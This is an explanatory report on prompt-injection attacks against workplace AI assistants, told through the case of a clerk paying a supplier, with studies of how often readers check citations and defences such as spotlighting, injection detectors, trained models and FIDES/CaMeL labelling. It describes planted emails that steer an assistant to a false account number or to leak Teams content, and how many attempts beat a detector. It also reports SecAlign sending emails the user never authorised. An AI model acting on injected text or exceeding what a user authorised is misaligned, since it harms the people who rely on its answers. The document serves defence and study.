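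The testers also saw Copilot look up recent Teams messages and include some of their content in the attacker's link. Clicking the link could then have sent that content to the attacker's server. Permiso called this a realistic path, not a guaranteed theft, because the outcome depends on the user's permissions, the company's link protection and whether the user clicks.

Permiso says the alert would work because people trust a Copilot summary more than the email it summarizes. It presents this as something users have learned, but it tested Copilot, not users, and did not show employees the same warning in both places. The claim is plausible because companies have spent years training staff to distrust email and very little time training them to distrust summaries. However, a security warning at the end of a summary about delivery dates is out of place, and some readers would wonder why it was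 there. Experiments on how people treat AI answers provide more direct evidence than Permiso's screenshots.

Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it by 28 January. Over the next two days, Microsoft traced part of the cause to the way certain apps displayed text and handled links. It began rolling out a fix on 17 February. The fix had reached all affected products by 11 March, 47 days after the report and about a third as long as Rehberger waited for his. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 on 12 March and credited Andi Ahmeti of Permiso.

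The GCVE record of the flaw lists Copilot's Android app, while Permiso wrote about Outlook and Teams without specifying the devices. The two accounts may describe parts of one problem, since Permiso saw different results in different email programs. A fix to display and link handling can make a false alert less dangerous by disabling its button. However, the alert's text might still appear in the summary, and a clerk could act on it, for instance by calling a phone number in it.

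### Provenance, support and truth

When the clerk checks a citation, she may want to know the cited item's history (provenance), whether the item really contains what the answer attributes to it (support), or whether the answer is true. Whether the account belongs to the supplier doesn't depend on what the contract or the email says.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as the answers below show. In all but one answer, the supplier's current account is the one ending in 4417.

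| The assistant's answer | Author of the cited item | Does the item support the answer? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417, citing the contract | Supplier | Yes | Yes |
| 9082, citing the contract | Supplier | No | No |
| 9082, citing this morning's email | Attacker | Yes | No |
| 4417, citing a delivery schedule with no account number | Supplier | No | Yes |
| 4417, citing the contract after the supplier has changed banks | Supplier | Yes | No |
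| 4417, citing an attacker's email that repeats the real number | Attacker | Yes | Yes |

A fraudster who has seen an old invoice can quote the real account in a first, harmless message to make his second message seem to come from someone who knows the business. A clerk who has opened the first email and found it accurate has a reason, though a bad one, to trust the sender.

The change of bank poses a different problem. The contract is genuine and correctly cited, but the payment still goes to the wrong account because the contract lists the old one. A clerk who always trusts the contract over an email would make the same mistake as a model that ignores every change-of-bank notice.

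The three checks also differ in the effort and access they require. Support is the easiest to check, because the answer and the cited item are both on the clerk's screen and she can compare the digits in a minute. A program could do the same. Provenance takes more work, since she needs to know which address the email came from, whether the supplier has used it before, and whether anybody has edited the file. Only an administrator can see some of those records.

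The clerk needs to know whether the cited account details are correct before she pays, and searching the same mailbox again is a poor way to find out. An attacker who planted one email may have planted two, so a second citation that agrees with the first may add nothing. The contract is good evidence of which account the supplier used when it signed. To confirm the current account, the clerk has to ask the supplier, using contact details that don't come from the message announcing the change.

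## How far readers trust and check cited sources

A citation can expose a false account number only if someone opens the cited source. Zenity's researchers joked that everyone checks references 100% of the time, but they hadn't measured how often people do. Other researchers have measured this, mostly with members of the public who asked a chatbot or a search engine general questions.

Some of these studies measure trust and others measure reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An accounts clerk could say in a survey that she distrusts her assistant and still paste an account number it gives her into the payment form.

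### An experiment with random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether a citation makes people trust an answer more, and whether it has to be relevant. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people (though the reported group sizes add up to 305) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in three sentences or fewer. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

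Some participants got valid citations, which were the top results of a web search for the text of ChatGPT's answer. Others got random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions. Because the search ran after ChatGPT had written its answer, even the valid citations did not show where the answer came from, and participants had no way to know this.

Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. Including any citations raised scores by a statistically significant amount, but the gain was modest compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically more than two points.

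The results for random citations are harder to interpret. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points but that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which would leave a random citation about 0.13 points better than none. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, that trust increased even when citations were random. However, the only direct comparison they report covers random citations that participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation (p = 0.38). The comparison therefore doesn't show how a random citation affects readers who don't check it.

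The lower ratings for answers with random citations are hard to explain. Readers could tell that an address was random only by moving the mouse over the numeral, which they did for only about one answer in ten. Those answers would have had to score nearly three points lower to reduce the overall average by 0.27, yet they averaged 7.55. Participants who came across a random link also didn't trust the chatbot less afterwards. Part of the gap in ratings may reflect a difference between the groups. The researchers' tests also treat some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, and this makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

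A larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), gives firmer evidence. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of some search pages. For each question, everyone saw the same wording, but only some saw reference links. The links raised stated trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

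The effect was significant for three of the nine topics, including policies to fight inflation, but not for the others, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. People also trusted the same text less when they were told that AI had produced it than when it appeared as an ordinary search result, so the links may have restored some of the trust lost because of the AI label. Readers may start with a different level of trust in a workplace assistant, because its links lead to the company's own files rather than to unfamiliar websites.

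### How often readers look

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants moved the mouse over a citation number in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.77%. The study counted this as checking the citation, which is generous because hovering showed only the page's web address and some of the movements may have been accidental.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. Among those shown five citations, 59 of 101 (58%) checked, compared with 24 of 96 (25%) among those shown one, perhaps because the mouse is more likely to touch one of five numerals than a single one. Lower trust was associated with more checking. Doubt may have led people to check, or an unhelpful address may have lowered their trust rating, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

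Three other studies report both higher and lower rates. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine AI systems and judged how accurate the answers were. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta.

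| Study | Task | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ordinary Google searches | Clicking a source cited in the AI summary | 1% of visits with a summary |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.77% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging answers for accuracy | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the most-checked system |
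| Kim and colleagues | Difficult factual questions | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers |

Pew's 1%, which Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* also reports, is the only figure in the table from people's ordinary browsing. But many Google searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, give people no reason to verify anything. Still, Pew found that people clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits instead of 15%. The students' low rate is more surprising because Ouyang and Narechania had asked them to assess accuracy. However, twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, and a mouse pointer doesn't record everything a person looks at.

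Kim and colleagues' average combines participants with very different habits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. A company's clerks may differ in the same way, with a few always checking sources and many never doing so. The company's safety would then depend on which clerk asks the assistant the question.

People whose job includes checking references don't always do it either. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false citations in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers and 94 authors. Of the reviewers, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Of the authors, 41.5% copied reference entries without checking them. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) gives a reason. The reviewers in that study presumed that a citation was sound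 until something looked wrong, and one called citation "something everyone implicitly agrees on". A well-written change-of-bank notice planted by an attacker gives the clerk no such sign that something is wrong.

### How many planted answers would pass

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much protection a citation gives. Let $k$ be the share of readers who check it and $d$ the chance that a reader who checks notices the fraud. The share of planted answers that get past their readers is

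$$P(\text{pass})=1-k\,d$$

If 9.77% of readers check the source and half of those notice a problem, then $1-0.0977\times0.5$, or about 95%, would not notice it. The half is an illustrative assumption. Using 9.77% for $k$ also assumes that a clerk would open an email to check a source as readily as Ding and colleagues' participants moved a mouse to do so.

How many readers notice the false number when they check the source depends on where the link leads. The genuine contract would show the correct number, but the attacker's email would show the same false one, so suppose that only one in ten readers who check the email becomes suspicious.

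| Share of readers who check | Link leads to the genuine contract, half of checkers notice | Link leads to the attacker's email, one checker in ten notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% pass | 99.9% pass |
| 9.77% | 95.1% pass | 99.0% pass |
| 25.8% | 87.1% pass | 97.4% pass |
| 100% | 50% pass | 90% pass |

In the last row, every employee opens every link. They catch half of the frauds that cite the contract but only a tenth of those that cite the attacker's email. For frauds that cite the email, what readers look for matters more than how many of them open the link.

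The calculation treats each reader separately, so it may overstate the company's risk. If 20 employees independently received the same false answer, the chance that at least one would notice is $1-0.951^{20}$, or about 63%, when the link leads to the contract, and about 18% when it leads to the attacker's email. But an earlier reader may already have paid, and the person who notices has to tell somebody. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44.4% of researchers said they would either verify a suspicious reference privately or ignore it.

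### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that citations protect readers. They chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant in the main study answered eight of them after seeing Theta's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation and whether it had three clickable sources.

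Good citations should make readers more willing to accept a true answer and less willing to accept a false one. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, citing sources lowered the share of participants who agreed with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. When Theta was right, citing sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%.

Sources protected readers less when answers included an explanation, and such answers are closer to what a workplace assistant writes. With an explanation present, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. An explanation without sources made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

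When shown a wrong answer, readers who opened a source reached the correct one 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The readers who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Their final answers were still wrong 63% of the time, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate.

Fewer people were wrong when Theta gave sources, but the group as a whole was also more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale and lowered the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%.

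Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might not help and could even do harm by making an answer look trustworthy. Their experiment doesn't conflict with Li and Aral's, because Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, while Li and Aral measured how much people said they trusted an answer. In the clerk's case, Kim and colleagues' experiment resembles the wrong citation in MITRE's catalogue, where the genuine contract contradicts the answer. It provides little evidence about a link to the attacker's own email.

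### Sources that seem to confirm one

A study of doctors comes closer to that case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question unaided. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

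Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. In the other 15 of those 23 cases, they gave up a correct answer even though they had read the sources.

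The percentages are imprecise because they are based on so few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its cause is less clear. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more favorably. Chanda and colleagues therefore call the finding observational and propose an experiment that would vary the quality of the citations.

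The study is more relevant to the clerk because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. Physicians judged only whether the text fitted the answer, much like a clerk who compares digits without looking at the sender. CORA's answer was also wrong in these cases, so no passage could have established it, and a more careful reader could have caught the physicians' mistake. Careful reading would not help the clerk, because the attacker's email does contain 9082.

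The physicians also knew medicine and had committed to an answer beforehand. A clerk may lack this advantage, because someone who asks the assistant for an account number usually doesn't have one in mind.

Telling staff to disregard citations would be a mistake. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases where they saw support, but in only 17 of 50 where they saw none. Relying on that support misled physicians in 15 cases and helped them in many more, so an attacker would be exploiting a habit that is usually sensible.

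Ordinary citation errors also make fraud harder to spot. The physicians judged that only 60.6% of CORA's cited passages supported its answers. Ouyang and Narechania rated the accuracy of 1,517 references from nine AI systems on a four-point scale. Average scores ranged from 2.27 for Qwen to 3.25 for ChatGPT. The ratings apply to the systems as they were in July 2025, and one researcher did most of the scoring. If links often fail to match their sentences because of ordinary mistakes, a clerk who finds 4417 in the contract may assume that the assistant has cited the wrong page again, and pay the account ending in 9082.

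### When a check is worth a minute

Skipping a check isn't always careless. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is false, $L$ the loss from acting on it and $C$ the cost of checking. With $d$ again standing for the chance that a check exposes a false answer, checking pays when

$$p\,d\,L>C$$

Kim and colleagues found that participants who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had sources but didn't open them. As a rough estimate, if the clerk's time costs $40 an hour, the extra minute costs her employer about 70 cents.

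Suppose a reader is about to pay a $40,000 invoice, and checking the cited source would expose a false account number half the time. Checking is worthwhile if more than about one answer in 29,000 is false. For a question where a mistake would cost $5, such as which meeting room has a projector, checking is worthwhile only if more than one answer in four is false. The participants in most of these experiments had even less to lose, so their low rates of checking may have been reasonable.

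If the link leads to the attacker's email and only one check in ten works, the break-even point for the $40,000 invoice is about one false answer in 5,700, which may still justify the minute. But if she only compares the digits, $d$ is zero and the check isn't worthwhile, however much money is at stake.

Her incentives differ from her employer's, because checking takes a minute of her time while the company would bear the $40,000 loss. If she asks the assistant 60 questions a day, opening a source every time would take about an hour, and her manager would probably notice the lost hour long before anyone noticed a prevented fraud. After hundreds of checks that find nothing wrong, she has good reason to think the next one won't either. Ding and colleagues saw no decline in checking over ten questions, but their session lasted about 17 minutes, too short to show what happens over a year.

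None of these experiments asked anyone to pay an invoice. A clerk with real money at stake might check more often than a volunteer answering a quiz question, or less often because she is busy and the link leads to a file in her own company's system. Being watched also seems to matter. In an earlier part of their research, Kim and colleagues had 16 people talk through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT, and those participants opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A company that tests its staff in a supervised exercise could therefore overestimate how often they check sources in their normal work.

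An assistant's work on an invoice is easier to score than most of its other work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models can give partly correct answers, which complicates any measurement of over-reliance. If the assistant gets an invoice's payment term right and the account number wrong, a survey question about trust in the answer won't show which part the clerk believed.

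### Warnings, training and forced pauses

Companies could try to change how staff respond to citations, most simply by putting a warning beside the answer. Li and Aral tested something similar by colouring parts of an answer to show how certain the AI was, with orange for low certainty and green for high. Trust fell when only orange appeared, and fell by less when both colours appeared. Although they trusted the answer less, participants who saw the colours clicked on fewer links and spent less time on it than those who saw it without colours.

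A certainty marker also seems poorly suited to flagging planted content. If an email plainly states a false account number, a model that relies on the email has little basis for rating the number uncertain, so it could easily appear in green.

Li and Aral also showed participants an explanation of how AI search works, using Google's own text about its strengths and weaknesses. On average, the explanation changed neither trust nor willingness to share, but it raised both among people who had never used generative AI. The text said that Google's use of high-quality web results helps to reduce errors, which may have reassured these newcomers. A company's notice to staff could have the same effect if it describes the assistant's safeguards at more length than its failures.

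Contradictions within an explanation were a more specific cue and worked better. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that came to about half. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned these contradictions, and three questions are limited evidence, but the result suggests that software that highlights conflicts could help. A clerk who sees both 4417 and 9082 in one answer has an obvious reason to stop. An attacker can remove that reason by getting the assistant to ignore the genuine source, as Eve did in the ConfusedPilot study.

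There is little evidence on training. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy even though the clinicians had been trained in AI literacy. The training didn't remove the harm, but it might have reduced it. Familiarity with the technology is no substitute for training, because in Li and Aral's experiment, people who used generative AI often, or who had worked in technology, trusted AI search more than others did.

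A forced pause goes further because it doesn't rely on the reader's willingness to stop. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as an intervention at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement and makes the person think analytically. An assistant might hide its answer until the user has written her own, or require her to open a source before she can copy a number. The approval prompts that some assistants show before they act are related. Liu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, warn that such measures add mental effort and can lead people to reject correct advice.

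Chanda and colleagues' procedure made physicians pause twice, though the researchers designed it to measure reliance, not to reduce it. Physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, then judge every source before they could change their own. They almost always rejected a wrong answer from CORA when its sources looked unsupportive, but usually accepted it when one looked supportive. Every group had the pauses, so the study can't show how much they helped, but it does show that people can stop, read the evidence and still choose the wrong answer.

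Liu and colleagues observed how some people hesitate without being prompted. They gave 77 participants, mostly students, a chatbot loaded with plausible false information and recorded every click and keystroke during three tasks. In the trip-planning task, people who accepted more of the falsehoods tended to copy whole paragraphs five or six times a minute and leave them unedited. In two of the tasks, those who accepted fewer often began by reading the instructions closely. The researchers picked these correlations from a large number of candidates. The patterns would also be hard to use as warning signs in an accounts department, where copying a number exactly is part of the job.

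A group of nine people in the quiz task paused for a long time before turning to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues interpret the pause as doubt, but the group ended up trusting the chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons whenever anyone asked for an explanation. A clerk who asks her assistant whether it is sure about 9082 could get a similar defence if its search returns the attacker's email again.

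## Verifying sources before and after the answer

Software can do some of the checking that a busy clerk skips. A company can inspect an email before the assistant's search reaches it, rank it below better sources, mark it as untrusted when the model reads it, and limit what the assistant may do with it. Most of these defences check an email's wording or origin, so they can miss a false account number in an innocently worded email from a familiar sender.

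### Screening incoming mail

In July 2026 Microsoft began adding a filter for prompt injection to Defender for Office 365, its email security product. Microsoft (2026) told customers that the filter looks for text meant to make an AI assistant reveal data, its tools or its standing instructions. Defender classifies emails containing such text as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before an assistant can process them. The filter is on by default for customers with a Defender Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence.

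Quarantine is a good place to stop an attack, because the assistant can't use an email that never reaches the mailbox. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 outside emails a day and one contains an injection. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail would hold back about 100 legitimate emails for that one attack. Administrators can put a sender on an allow list, but a supplier's exemption might then also cover an attacker who took over its mailbox. Microsoft published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate with its notice.

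The screen doesn't cover a file that an employee puts on the shared drive. It also can't detect a forged notice that contains no injection, although Defender's other phishing checks might, for example if the sender's address looks suspicious.

A company can go further and use the data-loss rule for external messages to keep all outside email away from the assistant. This blocks outsiders' false claims as well as their prompt injections, because the rule doesn't depend on anyone judging the content. However, it also withholds the supplier's genuine emails, and it may fail once a colleague forwards a forged one, since the forwarded copy has an internal sender.

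### Ranking sources by authority

Instead of excluding the email, the search could favour better sources. A developer could add a term for authority to the cosine formula:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)+\lambda\,a(d)$$

Here $a(d)$ is 1 for an authoritative source, such as a signed contract or the company's supplier register, and 0 for outside mail. The constant $\lambda$ is the weight given to authority. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the contract scored 0.58 and the forged email 0.94, so the contract ranks first only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.36.

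A bonus of that size would distort other searches. If the clerk asks when a delivery will arrive, the supplier's latest email might score 0.90 on similarity and the contract 0.60. With $\lambda=0.4$, the contract's score rises to 1.00 and it ranks above the email that has the answer. The company would need different weights for different kinds of question.

A supplier register would depend less on the bonus. Its entry consists of a name and an account number, so in the same example its embedding would be $(1,1,0)$, and it would score 1.00 before any bonus. But the search usually passes several passages to the model, and the forged email would still be among them. A stricter design would answer questions about bank details from the register alone. The company's safety would then depend on who can edit the register, because a clerk who updated it from the forged email would put the false number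 in the only source the assistant uses for these questions. The design also wouldn't cover cases like Eve's false sales memo, because many workplace questions have no register to consult.

Researchers have rarely tested ranking by sender against planted content. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a task where it would have helped. Their assistant failed to return the correct password-reset link from a mailbox because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. They suggest returning links only from trusted addresses, and perhaps inferring the valid domains from the user's question.

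### Marking text and detecting injection

After the search returns passages, developers can mark them as data, a technique called spotlighting. In the version Abdelnabi and colleagues used in the LLMail-Inject contest, software put markers around the emails, replaced the spaces between words with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in text formatted this way.

The contest compared spotlighting with several detectors. The table's success rates are for the level where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email and send it out, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The attempts are averages over all four levels of the first phase. The last column comes from a later test on about 25,000 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool.

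| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for signs of injection in the wording | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% to 67.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks emails as data | 52.9% | Not reported | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% to 94.9% |
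| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether the text contains an injection | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8%, detectors only |

The judge detected 99.4% of attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that tried eventually beat it. Repeated attempts explain much of this difference. If each working attack had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past the judge, 115 of them would give an attacker even odds of at least one success. Outside a contest, a company that notices dozens of rejected emails from one sender can block that sender.

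Avoiding detection also made attacks weaker. About 4% of the roughly 180,000 first-phase emails that the detectors missed triggered the email tool, compared with about 19% of the 183,000 they caught. A filter can therefore be useful even when an attacker gets past it, because the wording that passes is less likely to influence the model.

In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed the classifier, the judge, the system instructions and several other parts at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Marking can also make the assistant work less well. Almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, when it had spotlighting and a long context, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect the model couldn't process the altered text properly. The judge leaves the text intact but costs much more to run than a classifier.

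Developers can also train a model to resist injection. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, followed the injected instructions in fewer than 5% of attacks in older tests but in 32% of those from the LLMail-Inject contest. GPT-5, which was not used in the contest, followed them in about 23% of the contest attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found a stranger problem with this training. They asked SecAlign only to summarise business emails, some of which said an automatic reply was welcome and others that it was already approved. SecAlign sent an email in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 50% to 54% for the model Meta built it from. They suggest that SecAlign had learned to resist the usual injection patterns rather than to do only what the user had authorised.

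### When the planted text is only false

LLMail-Inject measured whether an email could make the assistant send a message. The clerk's forged notice instead gives the assistant a false answer, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of attack. It used questions from Natural Questions, a public collection, and planted texts that gave false answers, following the method of Zou and colleagues. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary injection on the same collection.

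| Defence | Ordinary injection succeeded | False fact succeeded | Correct answers when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 81% | 91% |
| PISanitizer, which removes suspect text | 5% | 67% | 91% |
| SecAlign++, which trains the model | 5% | 58% | 78% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 23% | 44% | 80% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 23% | 81% | 91% |
| Attention Tracker, a detector | 0% | 1% | 0% |

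PISanitizer stopped nearly all the ordinary injections but only a small share of the false facts. Attention Tracker appears to have stopped everything, but it also rejected harmless passages, and the assistant answered no questions correctly. The assistant ran on a small open model, and a stronger one might notice more contradictions. But Geng and colleagues point out that when the planted text is a false statement, neither the model nor the defence can verify it. Marking the forged notice as data doesn't help either, because the clerk asked for data.

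### Labelling data by origin

Information-flow control restricts what the system may do with data according to where the data came from, without trying to recognise attacks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks the method into three steps: labelling every piece of data, passing the labels on to anything derived from it, and checking them before each action.

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of this kind called FIDES. Each label has an integrity part, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality part, which can be a list of permitted readers. *SPA* (2026), a later system for assistants that keep information between questions, traces the two parts to older security models known as Biba and Bell–LaPadula. When the assistant combines two items, their labels combine as well:

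$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(\max(i_1,i_2),\;R_1\cap R_2),\qquad T<U$$

The result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read it. Bhatt and colleagues use the same intersection in their rule for participants.

Suppose the clerk's search returns the contract, which she and the purchasing manager may read, and the forged email, which she and its sender may read:

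$$(T,\{\text{clerk},\text{manager}\})\sqcup(U,\{\text{clerk},\text{sender}\})=(U,\{\text{clerk}\})$$

What happens next depends on what she asked for.

1. If she asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the system blocks the payment. A consequential action needs a trusted label, and the context became untrusted when the model read the email. The block applies even if the model has correctly chosen 4417.
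2. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to its sender, the system blocks that too. The context is untrusted, and the sender is not a permitted reader.
3. If she only asks for the number, the assistant may answer 9082. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, so the check does not apply.

FIDES can avoid the unnecessary block in the first case by storing the untrusted email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, so the model can read the contract and pay 4417. If the model instead passes the email's number to the payment tool, a policy can reject that value as untrusted. Somebody has to write this policy, because the general policies in the FIDES tests didn't check the values passed to a tool this way.

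The planning model can also receive limited information about the email without reading it. A separate model with no tools reads the text and returns only yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether the email announces new bank details. A yes could start the company's procedure for confirming such changes. The attacker could cause a false alarm, but he couldn't pass his account number to the planning model through a yes or no.

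### What the FIDES tests showed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. A basic assistant without label checks carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off, close to the 20 for the best filter in their comparison, and none with the checks on.

That zero depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data and which attacks they counted. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the test attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The researchers also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, including those that changed only text and affected neither the assistant's actions nor confidentiality. An attack that put a false account number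 in a reply to the clerk would fall into this group.

The security came at a price in completed tasks, even when nobody attacked:

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the failed banking tasks asked the assistant to read a file, such as an invoice, and follow its instructions, and the system blocked them as intended. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o handled variables poorly, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

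### CaMeL and later systems

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the plan from the data more sharply. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the mechanism. Suppose the clerk types "pay this month's invoice from the supplier". A planning model receives only her request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the invoice, extract the account and the amount, and make the payment. An interpreter then runs the program.

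In CaMeL, a malicious email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The email can still supply a value to an existing step, such as the account number 9082 for a payment. CaMeL therefore records every value's sources and permitted readers. Before the payment goes out, a policy function receives the proposed call, its values and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". A company could write a policy that denies payments to any account number taken from an email.

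*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically: changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. But the policy still has to require a trusted value. *SPA* notes that even in systems with detailed records of origin, protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the finance department adds a new payment tool and nobody restricts its account field, untrusted data can still determine which account is used, despite the proof.

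In the mailbox tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o ran the attacker's program far more often when one agent delegated work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to this arrangement by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent gives another. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. If the clerk's plan is "pay the supplier's new account if it has announced one, otherwise pay the old one", an email can trigger the first branch without changing the plan, so a policy on the account value would still have to stop the payment.

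Other work tries to reduce the interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that assistants with information-flow control needed human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than a basic assistant, while completing the same share of tasks. Its own system, Prudentia, cut approvals further by showing the model the labels and policies so it could plan around them. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict rule but describes an alternative, in which software estimates which inputs influenced an answer and passes on only their labels. This would let many more honest tasks proceed, but a wrong estimate could remove the warning from 9082.

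Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents. The system treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, which leaves a gap in protection. Microsoft asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

The announcement also advises developers to leave FIDES out if an agent has no privileged tools and "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". But the clerk turns a wrong answer into a wrong action when she types the number into the payment form. Costa and colleagues note that a system can also check the final reply. With this stricter setting, a company could require a trusted source for any statement about bank details. The assistant would then give 4417 or decline to answer, but it would also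 withhold a genuine change of account that arrived by email.

Labels are weaker against insiders. In Microsoft's trial with GitHub, the software labelled everything in a private repository as trusted. Labelling a company drive the same way would mark Eve's false memo as trusted. The FIDES framework allows a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written an item, and an answer drawn from two items carries both lists. This label would identify Eve as a possible author, but the company would still have to decide whom to trust on sales figures.

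### Showing the clerk what the search found

The same labels could help the clerk herself. Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs highlight where untrusted data came from. An assistant could do this with every answer about bank details, in a panel beside the reply:

| Account | Source and date | Sender or author | Origin | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
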